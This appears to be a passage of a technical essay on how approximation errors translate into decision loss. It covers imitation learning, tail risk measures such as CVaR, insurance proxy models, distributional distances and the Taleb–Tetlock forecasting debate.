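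These predictions have a uniform error of 0.1, and anyone who had them would pick the winner. But such weights exist for every possible winner, and a player who tries a losing machine learns only that it is not the winner. Finding the winner takes about 134,000 tries on average. With 20,000 features, there could be 72 billion machines.

Lattimore and colleagues also show how to avoid the search by accepting a larger loss. The learner measures the payoffs of a small set of actions, fits the weights by least squares and picks the action with the highest predicted payoff. The measured actions must be spread out enough to make the fit reliable for all the others, much as Chebyshev points keep a polynomial from swinging between samples. About 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 measurements are enough, and the loss is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

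The factor √(2d) arises because each measured payoff can differ from the weighted sum by up to ε, and these differences can combine in the fit in the most harmful way. For 50 features and ε = 0.001, about 290 measurements guarantee a loss of at most 0.022, even if there are a billion actions. Someone who knew the best weights would lose at most 0.002.

The results are compatible because guaranteeing a loss close to ε can require trying almost every action, but far fewer are needed if we accept a loss about √d times as large. In the slot machine example, the method that tries fewer actions guarantees only that the loss is at most 28.5, which is useless when payoffs never exceed 1.

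Approximation errors can cause a larger loss over a sequence of decisions than in a single decision. With a simulator that can start from any state, the method of Lattimore and colleagues loses on the order of ε√d/(1 − γ)². They believe the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved. For d = 50 features and γ = 0.99, keeping the loss to 1 out of a possible 100 requires an ε of about 0.000014. The method then needs on the order of 10¹⁹ simulated steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

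In prediction alone, if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, enough data brings the mean squared error down to the order of ε², with no factor of d. An agent that chooses its own actions has no such fixed distribution, and it does not know in advance which distribution to train on.

### Copying an expert

Expert demonstrations can supply the missing information. Du and colleagues prove that learning from them can take exponentially fewer samples than learning by trial and error. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Unlike in ordinary prediction, the network's actions determine which states it sees next.

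Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that errors compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a network learns to drive a car by imitating an expert, and makes a mistake in one in 1,000 of the states the expert visits. A mistake takes the car off the road, where the expert never drove, and the car never returns. Each step off the road adds 1 to the loss, so a mistake at step t of a journey of T steps can add up to T − t + 1. The expected loss is at most 0.001 times the sum of these amounts over all T steps, or about 0.0005·T².

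| Steps | Expected loss if the car returned to the road after each mistake | Expected loss if it never returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms that train over several rounds of interaction. A later method, DAgger, lets the network choose the actions, asks the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. The network's error rate is then measured on the states it visits. If the expert could recover from any mistake with at most 5 units of added loss, an error rate of 0.001 would add at most 0.5 units over 100 steps and 5 over 1,000, so the bound grows linearly with the number of steps.

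This improvement depends on recovery being possible, since a correct answer doesn't help once the car has gone over a cliff. Asking the expert during training can also be too expensive or dangerous, and many developers still rely on recorded demonstrations.

### An unstable system

When actions vary continuously, small errors can grow even faster. Suppose a drone is x(t) metres off course at step t, and

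x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is the correction. Without a correction, any deviation grows by 10% per step. Suppose the drone starts on course and follows a list of corrections that someone computed in advance. All of them should be 0, but each is too large by ε. Every step multiplies the existing deviation by 1.1 and adds another ε, so after 50 steps the deviation is

ε(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁴⁹) = ε(1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1,164ε.

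A feedback rule instead uses the current position to set a = −1.1x, which cancels the deviation in a single step. If a learned version of this rule is too large by ε at every state, then x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 1.1x(t) + ε = ε, so the error does not accumulate.

| Steps | Deviation with planned corrections | Deviation with feedback | Planned corrections if ε = 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16ε | ε | 1.6 cm |
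| 50 | 1,164ε | ε | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 137,796ε | ε | 138 m |

Suppose an expert uses the exact feedback rule, starting on course. The drone never deviates, so the demonstrations contain only the state x = 0 and the action 0. Of two networks trained on these demonstrations, one always outputs ε and the other outputs −1.1x + ε. Both have an error of exactly ε on the expert's path and differ only in states the expert never visited, so no test on the demonstrations can distinguish them. The drone drifts 1,164ε off course within 50 steps under the first network but stays within ε under the second.

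Making the network more accurate on the expert's path only delays the failure. If the first network's error were a tenth as large, its drone would take about 24 more steps to drift equally far. But if the network is accurate to within ε at every state the drone can reach, the deviation never exceeds ε, no matter how long the drone flies.

These states may cover only a small region. Suppose gusts of wind add at most 0.1 metres to the deviation at each step. A network that is accurate to within ε for all |x| ≤ 0.1 + ε keeps the drone inside this range, so the network's outputs elsewhere don't matter. This guarantee no longer holds after a stronger gust. If the network outputs 0 outside the range, a single gust of 0.2 metres puts the drone about 23 metres off course 50 steps later, even without further wind.

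### When the system itself is stable

Errors can compound even in a system that naturally returns to its course. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider systems in which the effects of disturbances die away exponentially, and experts whose actions are smooth and deterministic. They prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can still exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

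This is because a learned rule can destabilise a stable system. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + a(t), so any deviation halves at each step, and the expert always chooses a = 0. Starting on course, the expert again visits only x = 0. Suppose the imitator learns the rule a = 0.6x + 0.001. Its error at x = 0 is only 0.001, but the system becomes x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + 0.001. These are the same dynamics as the unstable drone's, and after 50 steps the deviation is 1.16. The imitator fails for the same reason as the bank's hedge, because the learned function has an accurate value but an inaccurate slope.

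A learner could avoid the problem in this small example by preferring flat rules. The result of Simchowitz and colleagues is stronger because it covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic rule based on the current state. The result has two kinds of exceptions.

One is a more complicated imitator, whose actions change abruptly, depend on earlier states or contain randomness that varies strongly with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues use this to explain why two popular robotics techniques work well. Action chunking chooses several actions at once, and diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing random noise. They also found benefits from such designs in their experiments.

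The stable example suggests why chunking can help. If the imitator updates its action only every ten steps and holds it in between, the deviation after 50 steps is 0.015 instead of 1.16, because the system damps deviations between updates. The same change would harm the unstable drone, because even with the correct feedback rule, an error of ε per step would grow to 16ε before the next update.

The other exception is when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. If the demonstrations in the stable example also covered deviations of up to 0.1, the rule 0.6x + 0.001 would be wrong by up to 0.061 on the training data instead of 0.001, and training could correct its slope. Demonstrations from an expert who sometimes drifts off course and recovers can therefore be more useful for training than those from an expert who never makes a mistake.

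## Which error measures take account of rare, costly inputs?

Several error measures between the mean and the maximum give large errors more weight than the mean does. The mean can hide large errors on rare inputs, and samples alone rarely give a bound on the maximum.

### From the mean to the maximum

Suppose an engineer tests a network on 100 equally likely inputs. The absolute error is 0.01 on 99 of them and 1 on the remaining input. The table shows how different measures summarise these errors.

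| Measure | Definition | Value for the 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | The sum of the errors divided by their number | 0.020 |
| L^p error | The p-th root of the mean of the errors raised to the power p | 0.10 for p = 2, 0.32 for p = 4, 0.63 for p = 10 |
| Exponentially tilted error | (1/t) · ln(mean of e^(t · error)), for some t > 0 | 0.027 for t = 1, 0.19 for t = 5, 0.54 for t = 10 |
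| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The mean of the largest errors that make up a share s of all inputs | 0.109 for the worst 10%, 0.208 for the worst 5%, 1 for the worst 1% |
| Worst-group error | The largest mean error in any of several groups of inputs | 0.109 for ten groups of ten |
| Uniform error | The largest error | 1 |

The L^p error, the tilted error and CVaR each have a setting that moves them from the mean to the maximum. According to *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), the tilted loss is the average loss at t = 0 and approaches the largest loss as t grows without limit. CVaR averages the loss over the worst share of inputs, and according to *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), it moves from the average loss to the largest as that share shrinks from all inputs to almost none.

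When errors are heavy-tailed, the tilted error is infinite for every t above 0 and the L^p error is infinite for large p, but CVaR is finite as long as the mean error is. If errors followed the Pareto distribution from the insurance example, the root-mean-square error would be infinite, while the mean of the worst 0.1% of errors would be 300.

CVaR also reveals more than a quantile, which is called value at risk in finance. In the example, 98% of the errors are at most 0.01, so the 98% quantile is 0.01 and doesn't reveal the large errors. The CVaR, which is the mean of the worst 2%, is 0.505.

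The worst-group error depends on the choice of groups. If two inputs in different groups of ten had errors of 1, the worst-group error would still be 0.109, but the CVaR over the worst 10% of inputs would rise to 0.208. The CVaR over the worst share s of inputs is an upper bound on the mean error of any group that makes up at least that share, including groups that nobody thought to define.

### When the inputs change

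The CVaR over the worst share s equals the largest mean error under any input distribution that makes no input more than 1/s times as likely as it was in testing. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states this for a finite set of outcomes and writes the worst share as 1 − α.

To see why, suppose an adversary wants to raise the mean error and can make each of the 100 inputs at most 20 times likelier, so no input can have a probability above 20%. The best strategy, as *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes, is to sort the inputs from largest error to smallest and give each the maximum probability until the total reaches 100%. The input with an error of 1 gets 20%, and four inputs with errors of 0.01 get 20% each. The mean error is then 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.208, which is the CVaR over the worst 5%.

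The storm-surge barrier's damage formula has a mean error of 9,500 euros, all of it from one storm in a thousand. Its mean error over the worst 10% of storms (its CVaR) is 95,000 euros. If the climate changed and these extreme storms became ten times as likely, the overall mean error would also be 95,000 euros, and the operator's mean loss would rise from 9,000 to 90,000 euros.

More generally, the decision loss at each input is at most twice the largest error over all actions there. The mean decision loss is therefore at most twice the CVaR of these largest errors under any distribution that makes no input more than 1/s times as likely as in testing. But any such distribution still gives zero probability to inputs that had zero probability in testing, so CVaR does not cover a surge higher than any in the test distribution.

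Other measures correspond to other limits on the adversary. The tilted error is the maximum, over all distributions Q, of the mean error under Q minus KL(Q‖P)/t. The adversary faces the same trade-off as in training with a KL penalty, with β = 1/t, but maximises the error instead of the score.

Another option is to limit the χ² divergence. If 1 + χ² is at most 10, the adversary can make the faulty input about 31 times likelier and raise the mean error to 0.315. This exceeds the CVaR over the worst 10%, which allows only a tenfold increase in likelihood. *DORO* (2021) proves that, in general, the worst-group error is at most the CVaR, which is at most the corresponding χ² measure.

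The CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error divided by √s, so an engineer who knows only the root-mean-square error can still bound it. For the worst 1% in the example (s = 0.01), the bound is 0.1005/0.1 = 1.005, just above the true value of 1.

### Training against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust training minimises a network's mean loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, where "loss" is the error measure used in training. If the set contains every distribution that makes no input more than 1/s times as likely as it was originally, this is equivalent to minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes the quantity being minimised as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size s.

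A convenient formula avoids searching over distributions. The CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds c, of

c + (mean amount by which the loss exceeds c)/s,

where losses below c count as 0. For the worst 5% in the example, c = 0.01 gives 0.01 + 0.0099/0.05 = 0.208, as before. Training adjusts the threshold and the network's weights together, and only examples with losses above the threshold affect the weights.

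Giving more weight to the largest errors can make ordinary predictions worse. Suppose the true function is 0 at 99 inputs and 1 at the remaining one, and the approximator must predict the same number for every input. Minimising the mean absolute error gives a prediction of 0, which is wrong by 1 at the rare input. Minimising the mean of the worst 10% of errors (the CVaR) also gives 0. If that share is below 2%, the best prediction is 0.5, which halves the largest error but raises the mean error from 0.01 to 0.5. A more flexible approximator could fit all 100 inputs and avoid the trade-off.

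### Large errors and large stakes

An error measure that heavily penalizes large errors can still fail to account for a modest error where the stakes are highest. Suppose two models predict the probability that a patient has a disease. As in the earlier example, treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 unit, and leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 1 unit if the illness is minor and 10,000 if it is fatal. For the 10% of patients who may have the minor illness, Model A predicts 0.35 when the true probability is 0.65. For the 1% who may have the fatal illness, Model B predicts 0 when the true probability is 0.01. Both models predict the correct probability for all other patients.

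| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| CVaR of the error, worst 1% | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Uniform error | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Largest error multiplied by the cost of leaving a sick patient untreated | 0.3 | 100 |
| Decision loss for each affected patient | 0.3 | About 99 |
| Mean decision loss | 0.03 | About 0.99 |

Model B has a smaller error than model A by every measure in the first three rows, but its mean decision loss is 33 times as large. A stricter measure, such as one that uses the worst 0.1%, would not change the ranking. Multiplying each error by the loss it can cause does change it, because the measure then accounts for extreme payoffs as well as extreme errors. On unbounded domains, dividing the error by a weight that grows with the input instead gives less weight to errors at extreme inputs.

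If the true payoffs of the test inputs are known, the engineer can also calculate the decision loss itself and take its CVaR. This is the most direct measure, but it applies to only one decision. If a new treatment halves the cost of treating a healthy patient, the engineer has to recalculate the CVaR.

### How much test data the tail needs

A stricter measure relies on fewer data points. In a test on 10,000 inputs, only 10 belong to the worst 0.1%. The sample may also miss the worst inputs, so measured CVaR tends to be too low. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) bounds the average underestimate by 3B/√(sn), where n is the sample size and all losses lie between 0 and B. The table applies this bound to 10,000 test inputs.

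| Worst share s | Test inputs it contains | Largest average shortfall, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 95% |

The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but guaranteeing 9.5% for the worst 0.1% would take a million test inputs.

Even a test with no failures leaves some risk. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If a failure costs 10 million euros, the expected loss could still be as high as 3,000 euros per trial.

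An engineer who can run the true model on chosen inputs can concentrate the tests where failures are expensive. If 3,000 tests on random storms of at least 4 metres produce no failure, the failure rate among such storms is below 0.1%, at the same confidence. Only one storm in a thousand is that high, so these failures affect less than one storm in a million. It would take 3 million tests to show the same thing with storms of all sizes.

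### Predicting the worst outcomes at each input

The same input can lead to different outcomes. A surge of 2 metres might cause 10 million euros of damage if a gate jams and none otherwise. A network trained on squared error learns the mean damage, but a cautious operator may want the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes at that surge.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, train networks to predict this quantity, for which expected shortfall is another name. A network cannot learn it directly, because no loss function has the expected shortfall alone as its minimiser. They therefore use two steps, described here for payoffs Y, of which the lowest are the worst:

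1. Train a network f to predict the payoff that only the worst share s of outcomes fall below.
2. For each observation, calculate Z = min(Y − f(X), 0) + s · f(X), and train a second network to predict Z/s.

If f is correct, the mean of Z/s at each input is exactly the expected shortfall. Small errors in f have little effect on the result. For example, suppose the payoff is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and s is 20%. The mean of the worst 20% is 1.5, and the method returns 1.5 for any f between 2 and 3. In general, the error in the result is roughly proportional to the square of the error in f.

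Extreme outcomes can dominate squared error in the second step. Yu and colleagues replace it with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small residuals but only linearly for large ones. They prove that this speeds up learning when payoffs are heavy-tailed. If the noise is guaranteed only to have a finite variance, and the functions have as many bounded derivatives as they have inputs, then halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with the Huber loss and 32 times as much with squared error, ignoring logarithms. With light-tailed noise, it takes about 8 times as much data with either loss.

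In simulations with eight inputs and 4,096 observations, the Huber version was much more accurate than the squared-error version for heavy-tailed noise and slightly more accurate for normal noise. Yu and colleagues also applied it to about 650,000 monthly rainfall totals from the United States to predict the mean of the wettest 1% of months. The link between El Niño and winter rainfall in southern California and along the Gulf Coast was stronger in these predictions than in predictions of mean rainfall, where it was only weak.

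The guarantee limits the root-mean-square error over inputs, so the network can still be badly wrong about the worst outcomes at a rare input. Yu and colleagues note that it is an open question whether neural networks can achieve comparable rates for the uniform error. The bound also contains a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of worst outcomes considered, so this factor is 100 times larger for the worst 0.1% than for the worst 10%. The theory does not cover shares that shrink towards zero as the data grow.

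### Polynomials in insurance

Life insurers fit polynomials over a wide range of scenarios but need them most for rare losses. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a loss that has a 1 in 200 chance of being exceeded within a year. An insurer that calculates this figure with its own model needs the whole distribution of losses, which would take several hundred thousand runs of a slow simulation.

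Many insurers instead use least-squares Monte Carlo. They run a few simulations for each of many scenarios, such as a fall in interest rates combined with a rise in life expectancy. The individual results are noisy, but a polynomial fitted to all of them averages out much of the noise. They then evaluate this polynomial, known as a proxy, on as many scenarios as they need.

In *Machine Learning in Least-Squares Monte Carlo Proxy Modeling of Life Insurance Companies*, Krah, Nikolić and Korn (2019) tested this on slightly disguised data from a real insurer with 15 risk factors. They fitted polynomials to 25,000 scenarios with two simulations each, adding one term at a time. They then compared the predictions with far more precise estimates from up to 4,000 simulations per scenario. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the mean size of the predicted quantity in each set.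 Available capital is the value of assets minus liabilities.

| Test scenarios | Available capital, 71 terms | Available capital, 150 terms | Liabilities, 71 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly spread over the fitting region | 5.2% | 4.5% | 0.29% |
| Worst 5% of losses | 9.1% | 8.7% | 0.28% |
| Close to the 1-in-200 loss | 10.2% | 7.3% | 0.18% |

The percentage error in available capital is much higher for large losses, but the percentage error in liabilities is not. Since the two errors were similar in euros, the difference probably arises mainly because the insurer has less capital left in bad scenarios, so the same error is a larger share of it.

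The polynomial for available capital gives clearer evidence that the overall error can mislead. As it grew from 75 to 91 terms, its overall error fell from 4.9% to 4.8%, but its error on the worst 5% of losses rose from 8.6% to 10.2%. The procedure chose each term for its fit over all 25,000 scenarios, so it did nothing specific to limit the error on the worst losses.

Errors in the same direction are a particular problem, because they shift the whole tail of losses instead of partly cancelling out. A larger polynomial for liabilities, fitted by ordinary least squares, overestimated them in 89% of the worst-5% scenarios. A different regression model reduced this to 81%. These errors would be on the cautious side for the insurer, since overstated liabilities mean overstated losses. Near the 1-in-200 loss, 56% of the values were too high, a bias that Krah and colleagues consider negligible.

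The chairman of an actuarial discussion, *Simulation-based capital models*, asked how to judge whether a proxy fits well enough without knowing the right answer. Crispin and Kinsley (2022), in *Eliminating proxy errors from capital estimates by targeted exact computation*, offer a solution when the proxy's error has known bounds. If every predicted loss is accurate to within Δ, the estimated 1-in-200 loss is also accurate to within Δ, and running the full simulation on a few scenarios can remove the proxy error from that estimate entirely.

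Suppose an insurer has 1,000 scenarios and uses the fifth largest loss to estimate the 1-in-200 loss. The largest predicted losses, in millions of euros, are 60, 52, 47, 44, 41, 40, 38 and 36, and Δ is 2. The fifth largest true loss must lie between 39 and 43. The true losses for the scenarios predicted at 60, 52 and 47 must be above that range, and those for scenarios predicted at 36 or less must be below it. The insurer therefore runs the full simulation only on the other four scenarios, and the second largest of the four results is the exact fifth largest loss. As with Li and Xiu's method for failure probabilities, errors far from the threshold do not affect the result.

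Crispin and Kinsley think some insurers could realistically run a million proxy scenarios and 1,000 full simulations. The number of scenarios that need a full simulation depends on Δ, which may vary between scenarios. In practice, insurers would set Δ above the largest error they saw in tests, but the error could still exceed Δ in other scenarios. The estimate also contains sampling noise because the scenarios are random.

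The 1-in-200 loss is a quantile, so it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Yu and colleagues note that the Swiss solvency rules for insurers use expected shortfall instead, and that international banking regulators have chosen it to replace value at risk for market risk. An insurer that must report expected shortfall needs a proxy that is accurate throughout the tail of losses, not just near one threshold.

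### Too much weight on the tail

Measures that focus on the tail of errors can be too cautious. The worst 1% of inputs may have nothing in common, so no realistic change would make exactly those inputs 100 times as likely. The user can choose the share of inputs to match the largest plausible change. For example, if extreme storms could become at most ten times as likely, the worst 10% is strict enough. Where the relevant groups are known, using the worst-group error avoids guarding against combinations that never occur.

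Tail measures are also sensitive to faulty data. Suppose one of 10,000 test records contains a typing mistake that produces an apparent error of 100, and all the other errors are 0.01. The mean error is about 0.02, but the mean of the worst 0.1% is about 10. Training that minimises this tail measure would concentrate on the typing mistake. *DORO* aims to make training robust to such outliers as well as to differences between groups. Ignoring the largest errors would remove the typing mistake, but it could also remove a genuine disaster. The Huber loss reduces the influence of extreme values without discarding them. If the data come from a simulation, the engineer can rerun the suspicious case.

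If a large network fits every training point exactly, the mean, CVaR and maximum of its training losses are all 0. These measures then can't distinguish a good network from one with large errors between the training points. Tail-focused training can still make a difference if it stops early or penalises large weights, so that some training losses stay above 0. Otherwise, the engineer has to add training points where errors would cause the largest losses, and calculate the CVaR on inputs that the network has not seen.

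## Which distances between predicted distributions bound decision loss?

Many models predict a probability distribution instead of a single value. The user then picks the action with the highest expected payoff under that distribution. Let P be the true distribution of outcomes for a given input and Q the predicted one. If every action's expected payoff under Q is within ε of its expected payoff under P, the 2ε bound holds by the same proof. The remaining step is to derive ε from a distance between P and Q.

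### From distance to expected payoff

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) describes a family of distances that give ε directly. Each distance is the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, over all functions in some class. If the class contains the payoff function of every action, the distance is a valid ε.

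The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If it equals τ, one can turn P into Q by moving a share τ of the probability to other outcomes. This changes the expected payoff by at most B·τ, where B is the payoff's range, or its highest value minus its lowest. (Agrawal and Horel use a convention that makes the distance twice as large.)

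Pinsker's inequality extends this to the KL divergence, since it bounds τ by √(KL/2). It holds for both KL(Q‖P), the mean under Q of ln(Q/P), and KL(P‖Q).

The Wasserstein distance W between P and Q is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn P into Q. If the payoff changes by at most L per unit of outcome, the expected payoffs under P and Q differ by at most L·W.

| Distance | Condition on the payoff of each action | Largest error in expected payoff | Largest decision loss |
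|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation τ | Range of at most B | B·τ | 2B·τ |
| KL divergence, in either direction | Range of at most B | B·√(KL/2) | B·√(2·KL) |
| Wasserstein W | Slope of at most L | L·W | 2L·W |

The factor of two is again necessary. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model predicts 50%, and a gambler can bet on either side for a prize of 1 euro. The total variation distance τ is 0.1. Both bets look equally good under the prediction, but a gambler who picks tails wins 0.2 euros less on average than one who picks heads, which is exactly 2B·τ.

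The total variation and Wasserstein distances can differ widely. If a model assigns probability 1 to a surge of 3.1 metres, and the surge is certain to reach 3.0 metres, the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 metres. If damage rises by at most 2 million euros per metre, the Wasserstein distance gives a useful bound of 0.2 million euros on the error in expected damage. If a dyke overflows at 3.05 metres, damage jumps at that height and neither distance gives a useful bound.

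### When payoffs have no limit

Suppose the outcome is 10,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, and a model predicts that it is always 0. The total variation distance is 0.000001, KL(Q‖P) is about the same, and W is 0.01. The forecast's error in expected cost depends on how fast the cost grows with the outcome y.

| Cost of outcome y | Expected cost that the forecast misses |
|---|---|
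| y | 0.01 |
| y² | 100 |
| y³ | 1 million |

If the extreme outcome is n and its probability is n^(−1.5), all three distances shrink to 0 as n grows, but the missed expected loss for y² grows without limit. The Wasserstein distance still bounds the error in expected loss for losses that grow in proportion to y, even though these are unbounded, because their slope is limited.

For payoffs that grow faster, the distance has to match the payoff. For y², one can replace the average distance that probability moves with the root-mean-square distance. The error is then at most this distance times the sum of the root-mean-square outcomes under P and Q. In the example, this bound is 10 · (10 + 0) = 100, which equals the missed cost.

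The KL divergence also bounds the error for some unbounded payoffs. Agrawal and Horel discuss an extension of Pinsker's inequality to subgaussian payoffs, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If the payoff under Q is subgaussian with scale σ, the error is at most σ·√(2·KL(P‖Q)). For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the bound is 0.1, which equals the actual difference in means. No bound of this kind holds for heavy-tailed payoffs, which is also why a KL penalty can fail to limit a heavy-tailed reward.

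### The omitted disaster

Even when payoffs are bounded, a distance that looks small may still be too large to keep decision loss low. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and costs 1,000,000 euros, so its expected cost is 100 euros. The table compares three forecasts that understate this expected cost.

| Predicted probability | KL(Q‖P), forecast to truth | KL(P‖Q), truth to forecast | Expected cost missed |
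|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Infinite | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00009 | 0.00036 | 99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00007 | 0.00014 | 90 |

If insurance against the disaster costs 60 euros, anyone who trusts one of these forecasts declines it and loses 40 euros on average. This loss is consistent with the bounds. With B = 1,000,000, the total variation bound on the first forecast's error is exactly 100, and the bound from KL(Q‖P) is about 7,100. Guaranteeing a decision loss of at most 1 euro through Pinsker's inequality would require a KL divergence below 5 × 10⁻¹³.

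The two directions of KL divergence differ because each averages over a different distribution. KL(Q‖P) averages over the model's distribution Q, so it hardly changes when Q leaves out a rare disaster. KL(P‖Q) averages over the true distribution P, and it is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur.

Most predictive models train on the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. As Agrawal and Horel note, this amounts to minimising KL(P‖Q), which is infinite when Q gives zero probability to a disaster that has positive probability under P. Variational inference, a common way to approximate a complicated distribution with a simple one, usually minimises KL(Q‖P) instead.

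Log loss is infinite if a disaster occurs after being forecast with probability 0, but this penalty affects training only if the data contain a disaster. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent records contain none, and a predicted probability of 0 then gives the lowest training loss. Even with unlimited data, forecasting one in a million instead of the true probability raises the mean log loss by only 0.00036, which other changes in the loss can easily hide. The Brier score gives even less protection, because the same forecast raises it by only about 0.00000001.

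### Forecasting events and forecasting payoffs

Nassim Taleb has long argued that skill at predicting whether events happen is weak evidence of skill at handling their consequences. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. This is consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 5%, since the mean change is then −0.8%.

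Taleb compares the true contribution to the mean from outcomes above a threshold K with K times the probability of exceeding K. The second quantity treats every such outcome as if it only just reached the threshold. As K rises, the ratio of the first quantity to the second approaches 1 for thin-tailed distributions such as the normal, and α/(α − 1) for tails that fall like x^(−α) with α above 1.

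The insurance claims from the earlier example have α = 1.5, so the ratio is 3. Multiplying the threshold K = 100 by the 0.001 probability that a claim exceeds it gives a contribution of 0.1, but the true contribution is 0.3. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the difference as a separate term, the integral of the probability of exceeding each level above K. Here that term is 0.2, twice the 0.1 that a forecast at K captures.

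The probability of exceeding a threshold and the contribution of those outcomes to the mean can move in opposite directions. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) includes the saying "payoff swamps probability". For example, suppose a venture's value has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 100, and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. With σ = 0.5, the value has a 40% chance of exceeding 100, and such outcomes contribute 60 to the mean. With σ = 4, the chance is only 2.3%, but the contribution is 98. Someone who tracked only the probability of success would conclude that the venture had become worse.

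Taleb's real-world example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 tried to protect itself against a collapse in property prices. Its positions gained from a mild decline but lost heavily from a severe one. The bank correctly predicted that prices would fall, but not whether the decline would be mild or severe.

His targets include forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for events and receive Brier scores. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend these tournaments in *False Dichotomy Alert* and report that their best methods won contests sponsored by the US intelligence community, with Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group and other competitors. The questions concerned events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely, and the aim was never to estimate the tails of distributions.

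Their stronger argument is that precautions against disasters also depend on probabilities. Society cannot prepare for every conceivable catastrophe, and without some judgement of likelihood, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology. Better forecasts would also reduce false alarms. They roughly estimate that catching half of the real threats would mean raising the alarm in 16% of harmless cases with their best forecasters and 31% with ordinary ones.

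In their reply, Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help anyone. It would help someone whose precaution costs 16% of the damage it prevents. For the fatal illness discussed earlier, a change from 0 to 1% made treatment worthwhile. In both cases the damage is a known amount, so the decision-maker needs only the probability. When the damage has no typical size, as in a war, they also need to know how it is distributed.

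The two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks call for forecasts of whole distributions and for scoring rules suited to the decision. They suggest logarithmic scoring because it heavily penalises a forecaster who gave a tiny probability to an event that then happens. But the average penalty can be tiny, as the omitted disaster shows, and it does not depend on the loss the event causes. They also concede that the benefit of their training may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested it on such events.

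### Fitting the model to a known decision

If the payoffs are known before training, the measure of error can include them. Loss-calibrated inference does this for Bayesian models, which combine prior assumptions with data to get a posterior distribution over the unknown quantities. The exact posterior is enough to find the best decision under the model for any payoffs. But *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that this does not hold for an approximate posterior, and *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) notes that the usual approximation methods ignore the payoffs.

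Suppose a machine's repair cost has a 90% chance of being 1,000 euros and a 10% chance of being 50,000, but the approximation must put all its probability on one value. KL(Q‖P) is lower at 1,000 than at 50,000. An owner who relies on the approximation at 1,000 declines a warranty that costs 3,000 euros, although the expected repair cost is 5,900. The approximation at 50,000 fits worse but leads the owner to buy the warranty, which is the right decision. Loss-calibrated methods trade off fit against utility by searching for an approximation that yields high expected utility while staying reasonably close to the posterior.

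*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes an early version from 2011, which alternates between choosing the best decisions under the current approximation and adjusting the approximation to suit those decisions. These methods correct only the approximation. If the model rules out the expensive repair, the exact posterior does too, and adjusting the approximation cannot fix that.

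Decision-focused training applies the same idea to ordinary prediction. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) consider a model that predicts costs, such as the travel time on each road, which an optimiser uses to pick the plan with the lowest total cost. They measure the model's error by the decision loss, which they call the SPO loss.

In one illustration of SPO loss, the travel time on each of two roads is a curved function of one input, and the model has to predict both times with straight lines. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the slower road for some inputs. The lines with the lowest SPO loss fit the data poorly, but they cross where the true travel times do, so the driver takes the faster road at all 20 data points.

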